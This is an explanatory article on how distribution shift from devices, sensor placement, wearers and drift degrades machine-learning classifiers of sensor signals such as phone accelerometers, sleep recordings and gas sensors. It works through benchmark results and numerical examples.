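# Out-of-Distribution Generalisation of Classifiers That Read Sensor Signals

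## What is a distribution shift for a classifier that reads sensor signals?

A sensor classifier is a program that assigns a label to a short stretch of signal from a measuring device. It may identify an activity from a phone's accelerometer, a stage of sleep from electrodes on the scalp, a chemical from a gas sensor, or a fault from a vibration probe on a machine. Engineers build the classifier with machine learning. They collect recordings, have people label them, and fit a model, nowadays usually a neural network, until its output agrees with the labels. They then use the model on recordings that nobody has labelled.

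Fitting of this kind assumes that new recordings will have the same statistics as the training recordings. A distribution shift occurs when they do not. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference in performance between the two is the generalisation gap. Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise activities from the motion sensors of phones and smartwatches as part of *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets. Its accuracy was 93.4% in distribution and 84.4% on devices absent from training. This gap of 9 points means that the error rate more than doubled, from 6.6% to 15.6%.

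### From a phone's motion to a label

Human activity recognition (HAR) is the task of labelling what a person is doing from sensors on the body or in a phone. Our example is a phone that distinguishes walking, sitting and stair climbing. Its accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes and its gyroscope measures the speed of rotation about the same axes, so the raw signal has six channels. In *A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition*, Napoli, Duarte and colleagues (2024) used typical steps to convert five public collections of such signals to one format, and named the result DAGHAR.

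Napoli and colleagues first converted all accelerations to metres per second squared, because some collections used multiples of gravity. They then resampled every channel to 20 readings per second. The collections had nominal rates of 100, 50 and 20 readings per second, but the true rates sometimes differed. WISDM's documented rate was 20, but its actual rates clustered around 50, 25 and 20, and fewer than half the samples matched the documentation. An accelerometer measures only total acceleration, including gravity, so they next applied a filter that removes everything slower than about 0.3 cycles per second and leaves the movement of the body.

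The last step was to cut the channels into three-second windows. A window is the unit that the classifier labels, and each one here has six channels of 60 readings, or 360 numbers. Other designers choose different windows; the UCI Machine Learning Repository, for example, distributes UCI-HAR, one of the five collections, in windows of 2.56 seconds and 128 readings, with each window sharing half its readings with the next.

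Many pipelines also normalise the readings, commonly by replacing each reading x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel. If μ and σ come from the training recordings, a new phone whose accelerometer reads slightly high will produce values that no longer centre on zero. Finally, the network computes a score for each activity from the window and outputs the activity with the highest score as the label.

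### Domains, and three ways for them to differ

X denotes a window and Y its correct label, and the joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination occurs. A domain is a set of conditions under which data arise, such as one device, body position, group of people or period, and each domain d has its own joint distribution P_d(X,Y). The classifier is trained on labelled data from the source domains and must then work on the target domain. A new wearer or a new pocket creates a new domain. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, sensibly add that a change of units or a rescaling does not by itself create one, because the process that generated the data is still the same.

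The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the window, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of windows that each activity produces. Shifts are usually named for the factor that has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the training volunteers were students who walk briskly, and the phone now belongs to a pensioner who walks slowly. Windows of slow walking were rare in training and are now common, but their correct label is still "walking". The errors arise because the model was trained on few such windows and is extrapolating.

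In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an office worker sits for much more of the day than a postal worker, even if both sit and walk in exactly the same way. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call this prior probability shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and give a numerical example. Two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the best threshold between them is 0. If the upper class rises to 80% of cases and each class has a variance of 0.5, the best threshold moves to about −0.23. A classifier that keeps the old threshold then misses too many members of the more common class.

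Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same window should get a different label in a different domain. For example, a phone's signal shows its orientation if it still contains gravity. The phone lies flat in a trouser pocket when the wearer sits, but it may also lie flat in a waist bag when the wearer stands. The signal from a flat, motionless phone should then be labelled "sitting" in the first domain and "standing" in the second, and more recordings from trouser pockets will not teach a classifier the second label.

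Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In activity recognition the activity causes the signal, so by their definitions a change in how walking appears in the signal is concept shift, even if the correct label for every window stays the same. In the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) drop the causal condition and consider only whether P(Y|X) has changed, which is the more practical test.

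Pure cases are hard to find. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention shifts in which both factors change at once, but set them aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such shifts are probably not rare in this field. When a classifier trained on one HAR collection is used on another, the people, the phone, its position and the recording protocol can all change together.

### Signals that change over time

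A signal is stationary if its statistics do not change over time. Its mean E[X_t] = μ and variance Var(X_t) = σ² are then constant, where X_t is the reading at time t. The full definition also requires the joint distribution of any set of readings to stay the same when all their times shift by the same amount. In a nonstationary signal, the mean μ(t) or the variance σ²(t) changes over time, or the frequency content changes while both stay constant.

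Nonstationarity alone does no harm. When a person gets up from a chair and walks off, the signal's variance σ²(t) jumps, and the classifier relies on that jump. Problems start when the relation between windows X and labels Y also changes over time, so that their joint distribution becomes P_t(X,Y) and the signal from walking in September no longer resembles the signal from walking in March. Drift is a gradual change of this sort, in the sensor's response or in the process it measures.

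Gagnon-Audet and colleagues accordingly define domains in two ways, and explain both with a smartwatch that monitors health. Wrists differ in size and hair from person to person. Treating each person as a domain gives source-based domains, and a good predictor for them ignores the peculiarities of the wrist. Heart rate, on the other hand, is low at night and high by day in the same person. Treating times of day as domains gives time-based domains. A predictor that has come to rely on the hour will raise a false alarm when its owner works a night shift, because a heart rate normal for work is abnormal for three in the morning. In a source-based arrangement every moment of a recording belongs to one domain, whereas with time-based domains a single recording can pass through several. (The word "source" does double duty here: a source-based domain may be a source domain or the target.)

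*HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for activity recognition, includes three source-based shifts: between persons, between body positions and between datasets. It also includes a shift in time, created by cutting each recording into chronological segments. These cuts are a convenience, since nothing in a long recording marks where one regime ends and the next begins. Wu and colleagues therefore write the training distribution as a mixture of N latent domains, P_train(X,Y) = Σ π_i P_i(X,Y), where the weights π_i sum to one and neither the domains nor the weights need to be known.

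### What training minimises

Let f be a classifier and ℓ a loss that measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The risk of f in domain d is its expected loss there:

R_d(f) = E_d[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this exactly, since the distribution is known only through examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the n labelled examples from all source domains and picks the f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). When a recording has many labels, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues average the loss first over its labelled moments and then over recordings.

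Their formal aim for OOD generalisation is different:

minimise over f the maximum over d of R_d(f)

with d ranging over all domains the classifier might meet, unseen ones included. Some invented figures bring out the difference. Let one classifier err 5% of the time in three domains and 45% in a fourth, and let another err 20% of the time in all four. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM prefers the first, whose average error is 15%. The worst-case objective prefers the second. A company that wants satisfied customers on average might reasonably side with ERM, and a hospital that buys one monitor for one ward might not.

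### Why the target must share something with the sources

The worst-case objective is useful only if the set of domains is limited. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows why with a two-class example in which a second domain has the same inputs as the original but every label is reversed. A classifier with error e in the original domain has error 1 − e in the reversed one. If both domains are possible, its worst-case error is at least one half, regardless of the model's quality or the amount of source data, so it can't do better than a coin toss. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues state the general conclusion that random guessing is the best predictor when the test domains are unrestricted.

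We assume that the signals for walking and sitting will not swap labels in the target domain, but the training recordings do not establish this. Researchers have made this assumption precise in several ways. The most common version is that some features are invariant, meaning that their relation to the label holds in every domain, while others are spurious and predict the label only in some domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) instead assumes that the training domains together span the whole range of the causal factors behind the label. For gait, they would have to include every manner of walking, which is unlikely in collections with eight or thirty volunteers. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves that learning from enough training domains is possible if the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with a covariance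 that differs between domains only by a scale factor. Its results on learnability are negative when the domains are unrestricted.

Source data alone can tell us little about how well a classifier will work in a target domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation of two source domains and a target in which a label depends on ten binary causes plus some noise. One classifier uses the causes and an extra variable that records the noise almost perfectly in both sources but is random in the target. It errs 1% and 4% of the time in the sources, and 49% in the target. A classifier that uses only the ten causes errs 20% of the time in every domain. A third uses only an effect of the label, which is produced by the same mechanism in every domain, and errs 3% and 5% of the time in the sources and 4% in the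 target.

Selecting for the lowest source error would pick the first classifier, which does no better than guessing in the target. The cautious rule of using only causes is safe here, but the resulting classifier does 16 points worse in the target than the third. Choosing the third classifier requires knowing which mechanisms stay fixed, and that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

### When target data become available

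Some settings relax the problem by giving the designer a look at the target. The difference between them lies in when the look comes.

| Setting | Access to target data | Does the model change in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None before deployment | No |
| Domain adaptation | During training, usually without labels | No |
| Source-free adaptation | After training, without labels; the source data are no longer at hand | No, once adaptation ends |
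| Test-time adaptation | As windows arrive for labelling | Yes |

In domain generalisation, an activity recogniser must work on a new model of phone without training on any recordings from it. In domain adaptation, its makers first gather recordings from the new phone, mostly unlabelled, and train on them alongside the old labelled ones. Source-free adaptation is useful when a maker isn't allowed to share the original volunteers' data and can hand over only the trained model. In test-time adaptation, the recogniser keeps adjusting while the phone is in use, based on single windows or small batches of sensor data.

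Unlabelled recordings from the target show its P(X), so they can expose a covariate shift, but they contain no direct evidence about P(Y|X). The flat phone in the waist bag produces the same signal as the flat phone in the trouser pocket, and only labels can show whether that signal corresponds to a different class in each position. Adaptation without labels therefore needs further assumptions.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

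Researchers use leave-one-domain-out testing to estimate how a classifier will do on an unseen domain. They hold out one domain, train on all the others, measure accuracy on the held-out domain, and repeat until they have held out each domain once. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied this procedure to seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and the benchmarks for signals have largely copied their protocol.

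Napoli and colleagues ran it on six domains, drawn from five collections, one of which, RealWorld, they split into thigh and waist recordings. For comparison, they also trained and tested within each domain, using different people for training and testing. A small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the signal, averaged 83.1% accuracy within domains and 72.2% on held-out domains. The change varied widely between domains. Accuracy on WISDM fell from 90.3% to 70.3%, while accuracy on the RealWorld thigh recordings rose slightly, from 69.8% to 71.7%, possibly because the training data still included the waist recordings from the same study, so the held-out domain was not entirely new.

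An average over folds is also a more lenient measure than the worst-case objective. The same network scored 63.3% on its weakest fold, a dataset called KU-HAR, almost nine points below its average.

The test is only as strict as the separation between the held-out domain and everything used to develop the model. Napoli and Borin keep the target out of pretraining, training, the tuning of settings and the choice of which saved version of the model to use, which is difficult to make without target data. They run six folds between datasets and four between body positions, and the position folds use the same people and the same device. A good score on the position folds is therefore evidence about moving a phone from shin to waist, but very little evidence about a different phone or a different person.

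## What changes when the device, its placement or the wearer changes?

A phone's accelerometer does not record a person's movement directly. Its readings also depend on gravity, on the way the phone lies in the pocket and on the quality of its electronics, so two phones can produce quite different numbers for the same step. A simple model of the sensor separates these influences:

y_k = D R(t_k) [a(t_k) − g] + b + e_k

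The k-th reading, y_k, has one number for each of the phone's three axes. The phone's true acceleration at time t_k is a(t_k), and g is gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared (m/s²) downwards. The matrix R converts directions in the room into directions along the phone's axes. The matrix D contains the sensor's scale errors, b is a constant offset on each axis, and e_k is random noise. Olsson, Kok and colleagues, in *Accelerometer Calibration Using Sensor Fusion with a Gyroscope*, use essentially this model for a phone at rest, where a is zero. Because the model subtracts g from a, a phone lying on a table reads 9.81 m/s² upwards and a phone in free fall reads zero.

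The classifier receives only the readings. A change in any term therefore changes its input, whether or not the person has done anything different.

### Turning the phone and moving it

Suppose a phone is upright in a trouser pocket with its y axis pointing up, and its accelerometer reads (0, 9.81, 0) while the wearer stands still. The next day the wearer puts the phone in sideways, and it reads (9.81, 0, 0) even though the wearer is standing as before. If the y channel had a mean of 9.81 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training recordings, its normalised value falls from 0 to −4.9, far outside the range the network was trained on.

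Filtering out gravity solves only part of this problem. Both channels return to zero when the person stands still, but during walking the up-and-down bounce of each step now appears on x instead of y. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every moment, so it can recognise a step anywhere in the window. But it has separate weights for each channel, so the weights it learned for a bounce on y help little with a bounce on x. A smaller turn mixes the two channels. If the phone leans by 30 degrees, a bounce of 3 m/s² appears as 2.6 m/s² on y and 1.5 m/s² on x.

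Moving the phone to another part of the body changes the acceleration a itself. When a rigid limb swings about a joint at angular speed ω, a point at distance r from the joint accelerates towards it by ω²r. If the lower leg swings at 5 radians per second, this term is 2.5 m/s² for a sensor 10 cm below the knee and 7.5 m/s² for one 30 cm below it, while a gyroscope would read 5 radians per second in both places. No such formula relates the shin to the waist, because the knee and hip bend independently, so rotating or rescaling a waist recording can't turn it into a shin recording.

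### Scale, offset and sampling

The scale factors in D and the offset b differ from phone to phone. *You Are Sensing, but Are You Biased?* lists small variations in manufacturing and electronic interference among the causes, and makers calibrate these cheap sensors only approximately. The readings of an ideal accelerometer, held still in every possible orientation, lie on a sphere of radius 9.81 m/s² centred on zero. Scale errors deform the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an offset moves its centre.

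Olsson and colleagues found this deformation in a Samsung Galaxy S5, whose readings at rest changed in size as they turned the phone. They estimated D and b by combining the accelerometer with the gyroscope. The corrected readings averaged 9.81 and 9.80 m/s² in two recordings, close to the local gravity of 9.82. On a Google Nexus 4, the same correction reduced the average error in the estimated tilt from 3.43 to 1.82 degrees about one axis and from 1.61 to 0.78 degrees about another. A tilt error of 3.43 degrees puts about 0.6 m/s² of gravity on the wrong axis, compared with 4.9 m/s² when a phone leans by 30 degrees in a loose pocket. The phone's lean therefore probably affects activity recognition more than its calibration does.

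A change in the sampling times t_k causes a different sort of error, because most networks receive the readings in order but without their times. At 50 readings per second, a filter that spans 25 readings covers 0.5 seconds, which is one whole step at a pace of two steps per second. At 100 readings per second it covers 0.25 seconds, or half a step, so weights fitted to the rise and fall of a whole step are applied to only part of one. A window of 128 readings likewise shrinks from 2.56 seconds to 1.28.

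When a network was trained at 50 readings per second, a walk recorded at a higher rate is equivalent to walking played in slow motion. This differs from real slow walking because a person who makes the same movements at β times the speed multiplies the angular velocities by β and the accelerations by β², so walking at half speed produces only a quarter of the acceleration. The misread recording combines the tempo of a very slow walk with the force of a normal one, and the volunteers' training data are unlikely to include anything similar.

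*Smartphone Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition Robust to Different Sampling Rates* (2021) points out that Android lets an app choose the sampling interval. Data from many users may therefore contain many sampling rates. The rate can also fluctuate within a recording when the phone's processor is busy, according to *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018).

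### The 2015 study of phones and watches

By 2015, activity recognisers had a reputation for performing worse across many people's devices than in published tests. In *Smart Devices are Different*, Stisen and colleagues (2015) investigated how much the devices contributed to this gap, using 36 phones, watches and tablets of 13 models from four manufacturers. Their recordings became the Heterogeneity Human Activity Recognition (HHAR) dataset.

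For one part of the dataset, 31 phones, four watches and one tablet lay still on each of their six faces in turn, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015). Comparing the readings gives the offset and scale of every axis. Suppose an axis reads 10.2 m/s² when it points up and −9.6 when it points down. Half the sum of the two readings is the offset, 0.3, and half their difference is 9.9, so the scale is about 1% too high. A single orientation would not be enough, because a table that slopes by one degree adds 0.17 m/s² to an axis, which looks just like an offset.

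For the other part, nine people carried eight phones and four watches while they cycled, sat, stood, walked and went up and down stairs. There were two units of each phone model, so the signals can be compared between models and between supposedly identical phones. Each device recorded at the highest rate it allowed. Several phones recorded the same walk at once, so most of the disagreement between their signals comes from the devices and only a little from their exact positions. *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022) lists the properties that differed: precision, gain, resolution, offset, sampling rate and the stability of that rate.

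Stisen and colleagues concluded that these differences impair recognition significantly, by amounts that vary between devices and recognition techniques. They also proposed a remedy based on clustering. The nine-point gap that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues found on unseen devices comes from HHAR. The same nine people supplied the recordings, so new wearers did not contribute to the gap, but new placements may have. According to *SelfHAR* (2021), the phones were worn around the waist and the watches on the arms, so holding out a watch can change the placement as well as the electronics. The effect of a new device worn in the same place is therefore probably smaller than nine points.

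### Measuring a shift by guessing the domain

Dey and colleagues found in 2014 that accelerometers differ enough that their readings often identify the individual phone, as *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* recounts. The same idea can be used to measure distribution shift. The more accurately a simple classifier identifies which of two domains a window comes from, the more the domains differ.

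Napoli and Borin used this measure, the proxy A-distance, on eight sets of phone recordings. For each pair of sets, they took equal numbers of windows and converted each window to its frequency content. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict which set a window came from, and measured its accuracy, a, on held-out windows. The normalised distance is 2a − 1, with negative values set to zero. Chance accuracy, 0.5, gives a distance of 0, and perfect accuracy gives 1.

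Four of the eight sets come from one study, RealWorld, whose participants carried phones on the shin, thigh, waist and upper arm. The other four come from separate studies with the phone at the waist or in a pocket. This lets researchers compare a change of position with a change of dataset.

| What differs between the two sets | Pairs | Mean distance, 2a − 1 | Implied accuracy, a |
|---|---|---|---|
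| Position only | 6 | 0.912 | 95.6% |
| Dataset only | 4 | 0.781 | 89.1% |
| Both | 18 | 0.876 | 93.8% |

The paper labels these figures as distances in a table's caption but as accuracies in the table's column heading and the main text. They are probably distances, calculated as 2a − 1 from the accuracy a, because that fits the formula in the methods and a scale on which 0 means "indistinguishable". If they were accuracies, the distances would be 0.824, 0.562 and 0.752, and their order would be the same.

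Changing only the position thus altered the signals more than changing the people, phones and laboratory while keeping the position roughly constant. This may be partly because RealWorld's positions are far apart, since five of its six pairs include the shin or the upper arm. But even the most similar pair had a distance of 0.86. Oddly, changing both factors gave a smaller distance than changing the position alone. The way positions are classified may partly explain this, because a phone strapped to the thigh and one in a trouser pocket count as different positions although they move in much the same way.

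Domains that are easy to tell apart need not be difficult for an activity classifier, which may be able to ignore the differences between them. The proxy A-distance also measures only differences in P(X), so it cannot detect concept shift. In this case, though, accuracy agrees with the proxy A-distance. With ordinary training, the four networks that Napoli and Borin tested averaged about 68% accuracy on an unseen dataset and about 48% on an unseen position. The position tests were harder in that they had three source domains instead of five, but they had the advantage of using the same people and type of phone in training and testing.

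The shift across the four positions is small for sitting and standing but considerable for walking and climbing stairs, as the measurement model predicts. Once gravity is removed from the readings, a phone on a motionless body reads near zero wherever it is placed, and the shin and waist accelerate differently only when the body moves.

### New people, new devices and new positions compared

In *BenchHAR*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the three kinds of change on a larger collection, with 14 datasets and more than 300 people. They cut the signals into six-second windows and used eight activities, from lying to jumping. Their networks learned features from unlabelled source recordings before a classifier learned the labels.

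The reported F1 score combines two proportions for each activity: the share of the activity's windows that the classifier finds, and the share of the windows labelled as that activity that belong to it. The score is high only if both are high. The table gives the mean score across four methods, in per cent, first with the accelerometer alone and then with the gyroscope added.

| Training data → test data | Accelerometer | With gyroscope |
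|---|---|---|
| Some people → other people | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Consumer devices → research devices | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Research devices → consumer devices | 50.8 | 48.3 |
| Trunk → arms | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| Trunk → legs | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| Arms → trunk | 49.6 | 47.7 |
| Arms → legs | 42.6 | 42.5 |
| Legs → trunk | 44.4 | 47.8 |
| Legs → arms | 44.0 | 47.7 |

New people were clearly the easiest case, and new positions were on the whole the hardest. The sizes of the differences should be read with care, because the three tests don't isolate their factors equally well. When Cai and colleagues held out people, the training data still included other people from the same studies, with the same devices and instructions. Consumer and research devices mostly come from different studies, so the device test probably changes the people and the protocol too. In the device and position tests, the classifier also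 trained on fewer kinds of recordings, which could explain the lower scores. Having fewer labels probably doesn't explain them, since scores stopped improving once the classifier had about a tenth of the labelled data.

Two of the paper's practical conclusions are weaker than they sound. The first is that data from the limbs transfer better to the trunk than the reverse. With the accelerometer alone, this holds for the legs (44.4 from leg to trunk, 38.3 from trunk to leg), but the arms show almost no difference (49.6 and 49.5). With the gyroscope added, trunk data transfer better to the arms (52.5) than arm data do to the trunk (47.7). The second conclusion is that consumer devices supply better training data than research devices. Training on consumer devices does score five to eight points higher, but the two tests use different test recordings, and the research recordings may be easier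 to classify.

### New machines and new age groups in sleep recordings

Signals from scalp electrodes have no gravity term, but they also depend on the equipment and the wearer. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained networks on three collections of these recordings. In CAP, the network identifies the stage of sleep, and the five domains are different recording machines. SEDFx has the same task, with four age groups as domains. In PCL, the network identifies which movement a person is imagining, using recordings from three research groups. These are the 2022 results for ordinary training, with HHAR for comparison.

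| Dataset | What is new in testing | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Recording machine | 75.1% | 62.8% | 12.3 |
| PCL | Research group's dataset | 73.6% | 64.3% | 9.3 |
| HHAR | Phone or watch | 93.4% | 84.4% | 9.0 |
| SEDFx | Age group | 72.5% | 67.3% | 5.2 |

The new machine has the largest gap and the new age group the smallest. The order changes if we compare relative increases in the error rate, which more than doubles in HHAR, grows by half in CAP, from 24.9% to 37.2%, and grows by about a fifth in SEDFx. CAP has the highest error rate of the four after the shift, but its classifier was already far from reliable before it.

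CAP's gap also reflects more than differences in electronics. Each machine presumably recorded different sleepers, and a hospital with a different machine may well have different patients and different staff attaching the electrodes. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues are right to worry about false confidence, because a clinic that tests such a system on new patients but on its old machine would never observe this drop.

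### How wearers differ

People move differently, and the measurement model assigns these differences to a. *Physically Plausible Data Augmentations for Wearable IMU-based Human Activity Recognition* (Oishi, Birch and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of longer strides and deeper squats, which follow from a person's flexibility, strength and intentions. Under the β² rule, someone who makes the same walking movements 20% faster produces accelerations 44% larger. Bodies and habits also affect the other terms. The thickness of a wrist determines where a watch sits, and some people wear the watch on the dominant hand or with the screen facing inwards, which changes R.

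Many of these differences are covariate shifts. They can become concept shifts if the classifier relies on a summary of the window that discards something important. Let Z be such a summary, for example the step rate. Then

P(Y|Z) = Σ_x P(Y|x) P(x|Z)

where the sum covers all windows x with that summary. Even if P(Y|x) is the same for everyone, new wearers can change P(x|Z), the mixture of windows behind a given step rate, and this changes P(Y|Z).

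Suppose, for illustration, that at 2.5 steps per second, 80% of the adult volunteers' windows are running and 20% are hurried walking. Small children take quick steps because their legs are short, so suppose that 10% of their windows at this rate are running and 90% are walking. A classifier that labels every window at this rate "running" is wrong 20% of the time for the adults and 90% of the time for the children. The complete signal may still show whether both feet leave the ground. If it does, a classifier that uses this feature could be right for both groups.

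Illness can produce concept shift even in the complete signal. A person who shuffles behind a walking frame may move the waist so little that the recording resembles that of a healthy person shifting from foot to foot, which should be labelled "standing". A tremor can make a seated patient's watch oscillate much as a healthy wearer's does during a rhythmic hand task. If two such windows are indistinguishable, a classifier needs a second sensor or information about the wearer to label both correctly.

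There is little direct evidence on sub-populations. In sleep staging, performance on SEDFx drops by about five points for a new age group. For activity recognition, *Tracking the Evolution of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Human Movement* reviews a study by Del Rosario and colleagues in which 57 people carried a phone in a trouser pocket. A decision tree built on data from the older participants was more robust across age groups. Perhaps older people move in more varied ways, so their recordings cover more of younger people's movements than the reverse. One study of this size can't establish that, but it suggests that the variety of volunteers matters as well as their number, and that recruiting mainly students is a poor choice for a product that pensioners will use.

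Testing a classifier on people who also supplied training data does not show how well it works on new wearers. In *Subject-Dependent and -Independent Human Activity Recognition with Person-Specific and -Independent Models*, Scheurer, Tedesco and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish performance on known users from performance on unknown users. Only performance on unknown users is relevant to a buyer who supplied no training data.

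### What preprocessing can undo

Differences in units are easy to remove completely. Differences in sampling rate are nearly as easy to remove if the designer knows the true rate. Interpolation puts every recording on a common time grid, but the fastest movements are lost. A grid of 20 readings per second, for example, cannot represent anything above 10 cycles per second. If the rate fluctuates, the designer needs reliable time stamps for the individual readings. *Mitigating sensor differences for phone-based human activity recognition* reports that interpolation, filtering and removing outliers helped on data from four different phones.

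Offset and scale errors can also be reversed in principle, since the corrected reading is D⁻¹(y − b) once D and b are known. But to estimate D and b, the owner has to rest the phone in several orientations or turn it in a controlled way, and few owners will do that for an app. The filter that removes gravity also removes a constant offset without calibration, but it leaves scale errors in place.

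A program can only partly correct for the device's rotation. It can estimate the tilt from gravity and rotate the readings until one axis is vertical, but the accelerometer has no comparable reference for horizontal direction, so the classifier may still confuse forwards with sideways. Alternatively, the program can replace the three channels with their magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which is the same in every orientation. The classifier then cannot distinguish an upward push from a forward one, or an upright phone from a flat one, since both read 9.81 m/s² at rest.

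Normalising each window by its own mean and standard deviation is a more drastic repair, since it removes offset and scale without any knowledge of the device. Cai and colleagues normalise every window individually to reduce differences in magnitude between devices and habits. But this also removes the amplitude of the movement, which is a large part of the difference between strolling and running. Normalising each channel separately also magnifies the noise from a motionless phone to the size of a walk. As with the step rate, discarding information can turn a harmless covariate shift into a concept shift.

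No standard preprocessing step undoes a change of position or wearer. Napoli and Borin measured their distances after resampling, converting units and removing gravity, and the positions were still almost perfectly distinguishable. The training data therefore has to include more variety, either from more volunteers and positions or from artificial changes to existing recordings (data augmentation).

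Common augmentations multiply the recorded signal by a factor to imitate larger movements, or compress it in time to imitate faster ones. Oishi and colleagues object that multiplying the signal also multiplies gravity, which is the same for everybody, and that compressing it doesn't change the size of the accelerations. Both objections are correct when the wearer changes. When the device changes, however, these simple augmentations are quite realistic, because a sensor with a scale error also multiplies gravity, and a misread sampling rate alters the tempo without altering the size of the accelerations. The suitable augmentation therefore depends on which term of the measurement model the designer expects to change.

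To imitate different people and placements more faithfully, Oishi and colleagues reconstructed the movement of the wearer's joints from video or motion capture. They then changed the joint angles, the speed, the sensor's position, or its noise and offset, and calculated what an accelerometer and a gyroscope would have measured. On three datasets, F1 scores were on average 3.7 points higher than with the corresponding manipulations of the signal itself, and up to 13 points higher. For methods with several possible settings, they reported the best result in both approaches, so the individual scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

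In one test by Oishi and colleagues, which comes close to everyday use, specialists attached the sensors for the training recordings and participants attached their own for the test recordings. The default simulated misalignment of up to 25 degrees was too small, so the researchers also simulated turns of up to 90 degrees around the forearm and sensors put on backwards. They chose these additions to match the misalignment in the test data. A designer who has never seen the target domain would have to guess how carelessly people will put the device on.

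## What does drift over time do to a trained classifier?

A classifier can lose accuracy even if the device, its position and the wearer all stay the same. Its weights are fixed after training, but the sensor ages, the skin under an electrode dries out, and the wearer's habits change. These changes happen at very different speeds.

### Four time scales

| Time scale | Typical causes |
|---|---|
| Within a window (seconds) | Movement, such as standing up or breaking into a run |
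| Between windows of one session (minutes to hours) | Muscle fatigue, sweat, a slipping strap, a sensor warming up |
| Between sessions (days) | Re-attached electrodes, drier or wetter skin, a different posture |
| Over months or seasons | Sensor ageing and poisoning, temperature and humidity, changed routines |

Change within a window is mostly useful, and causes trouble mainly when one window contains two activities but has only one label.

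Gas sensors provide the clearest examples of slow drift. A metal-oxide sensor detects gas through changes in its electrical resistance, which occur when the gas reacts at the sensor's heated surface. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) distinguish ageing, in which the surface slowly reorganises, from poisoning, in which earlier gases or other contaminants bind to it. Humidity, temperature and pressure also affect the response. In the wind-tunnel recordings the team analysed, the sensors' resting values drifted most near the centre line, where the team expected the highest gas concentrations, so exposure to the gases may itself cause some of the drift.

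Changed routines cause label shift even if the phone's sensor is stable. For example, someone might cycle to work in summer and take the bus in winter.

### A fixed threshold and a moving baseline

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature to separate two equally common classes, A and B. In training, the feature has a mean of 0 for A and 2 for B. Both distributions are normal with a variance of 1, so the best threshold is 1. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

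Now let the sensor's baseline drift upwards by δ, which adds δ to every reading. If the threshold stays at 1, then

accuracy = ½ [Φ(1 − δ) + Φ(1 + δ)]

| Drift δ | A correct | B correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 57.9% |

All the additional errors are in class A, while accuracy on class B improves. If B stands for "gas leak", the detector will rarely miss a leak but will raise more and more false alarms. Accuracy falls slowly at first, by less than one point at a drift of 0.25, so a check soon after installation could easily miss the decline.

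The two classes are as far apart as before, and moving the threshold to 1 + δ would restore the 84% accuracy. But we could not learn where to move it from more training data collected before the drift. In training, a reading of 1.5 was more likely to come from B, but after a drift of 2 it is more likely to come from A. This is concept shift, even though only the sensor's baseline has changed.

### When subtracting the baseline works

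Subtracting a separately measured baseline removes this kind of drift completely, whatever the size of δ. A gas sensor, for example, can measure its baseline by sampling clean air before each test. This subtraction does not remove drift that occurs during the test. Dennler and colleagues subtracted the average of the first tenth of a second from each recording, but enough drift remained within the recordings to help a classifier guess the gas before it was released.

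A wearable device rarely has a reference equivalent to clean air. Its software can subtract a recent average instead, but that average also depends on what the wearer has been doing. In the example, the training average is 1, so subtracting it moves the threshold to 0. If the wearer now spends 80% of the time in class B, the recent average is 1.6 + δ. Subtracting it puts A at −1.6 and B at 0.4, and accuracy is 0.2 Φ(1.6) + 0.8 Φ(0.4), or 71%. Subtraction removes the drift but makes the classifier sensitive to the class frequencies. With no drift and no subtraction, accuracy would have stayed at 84%.

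Subtracting each window's own average is even worse if the classes differ only in level, because it removes the only difference between them and accuracy falls to 50%. This happens with accelerometer data when a filter removes gravity, since standing still and lying still then look much the same.

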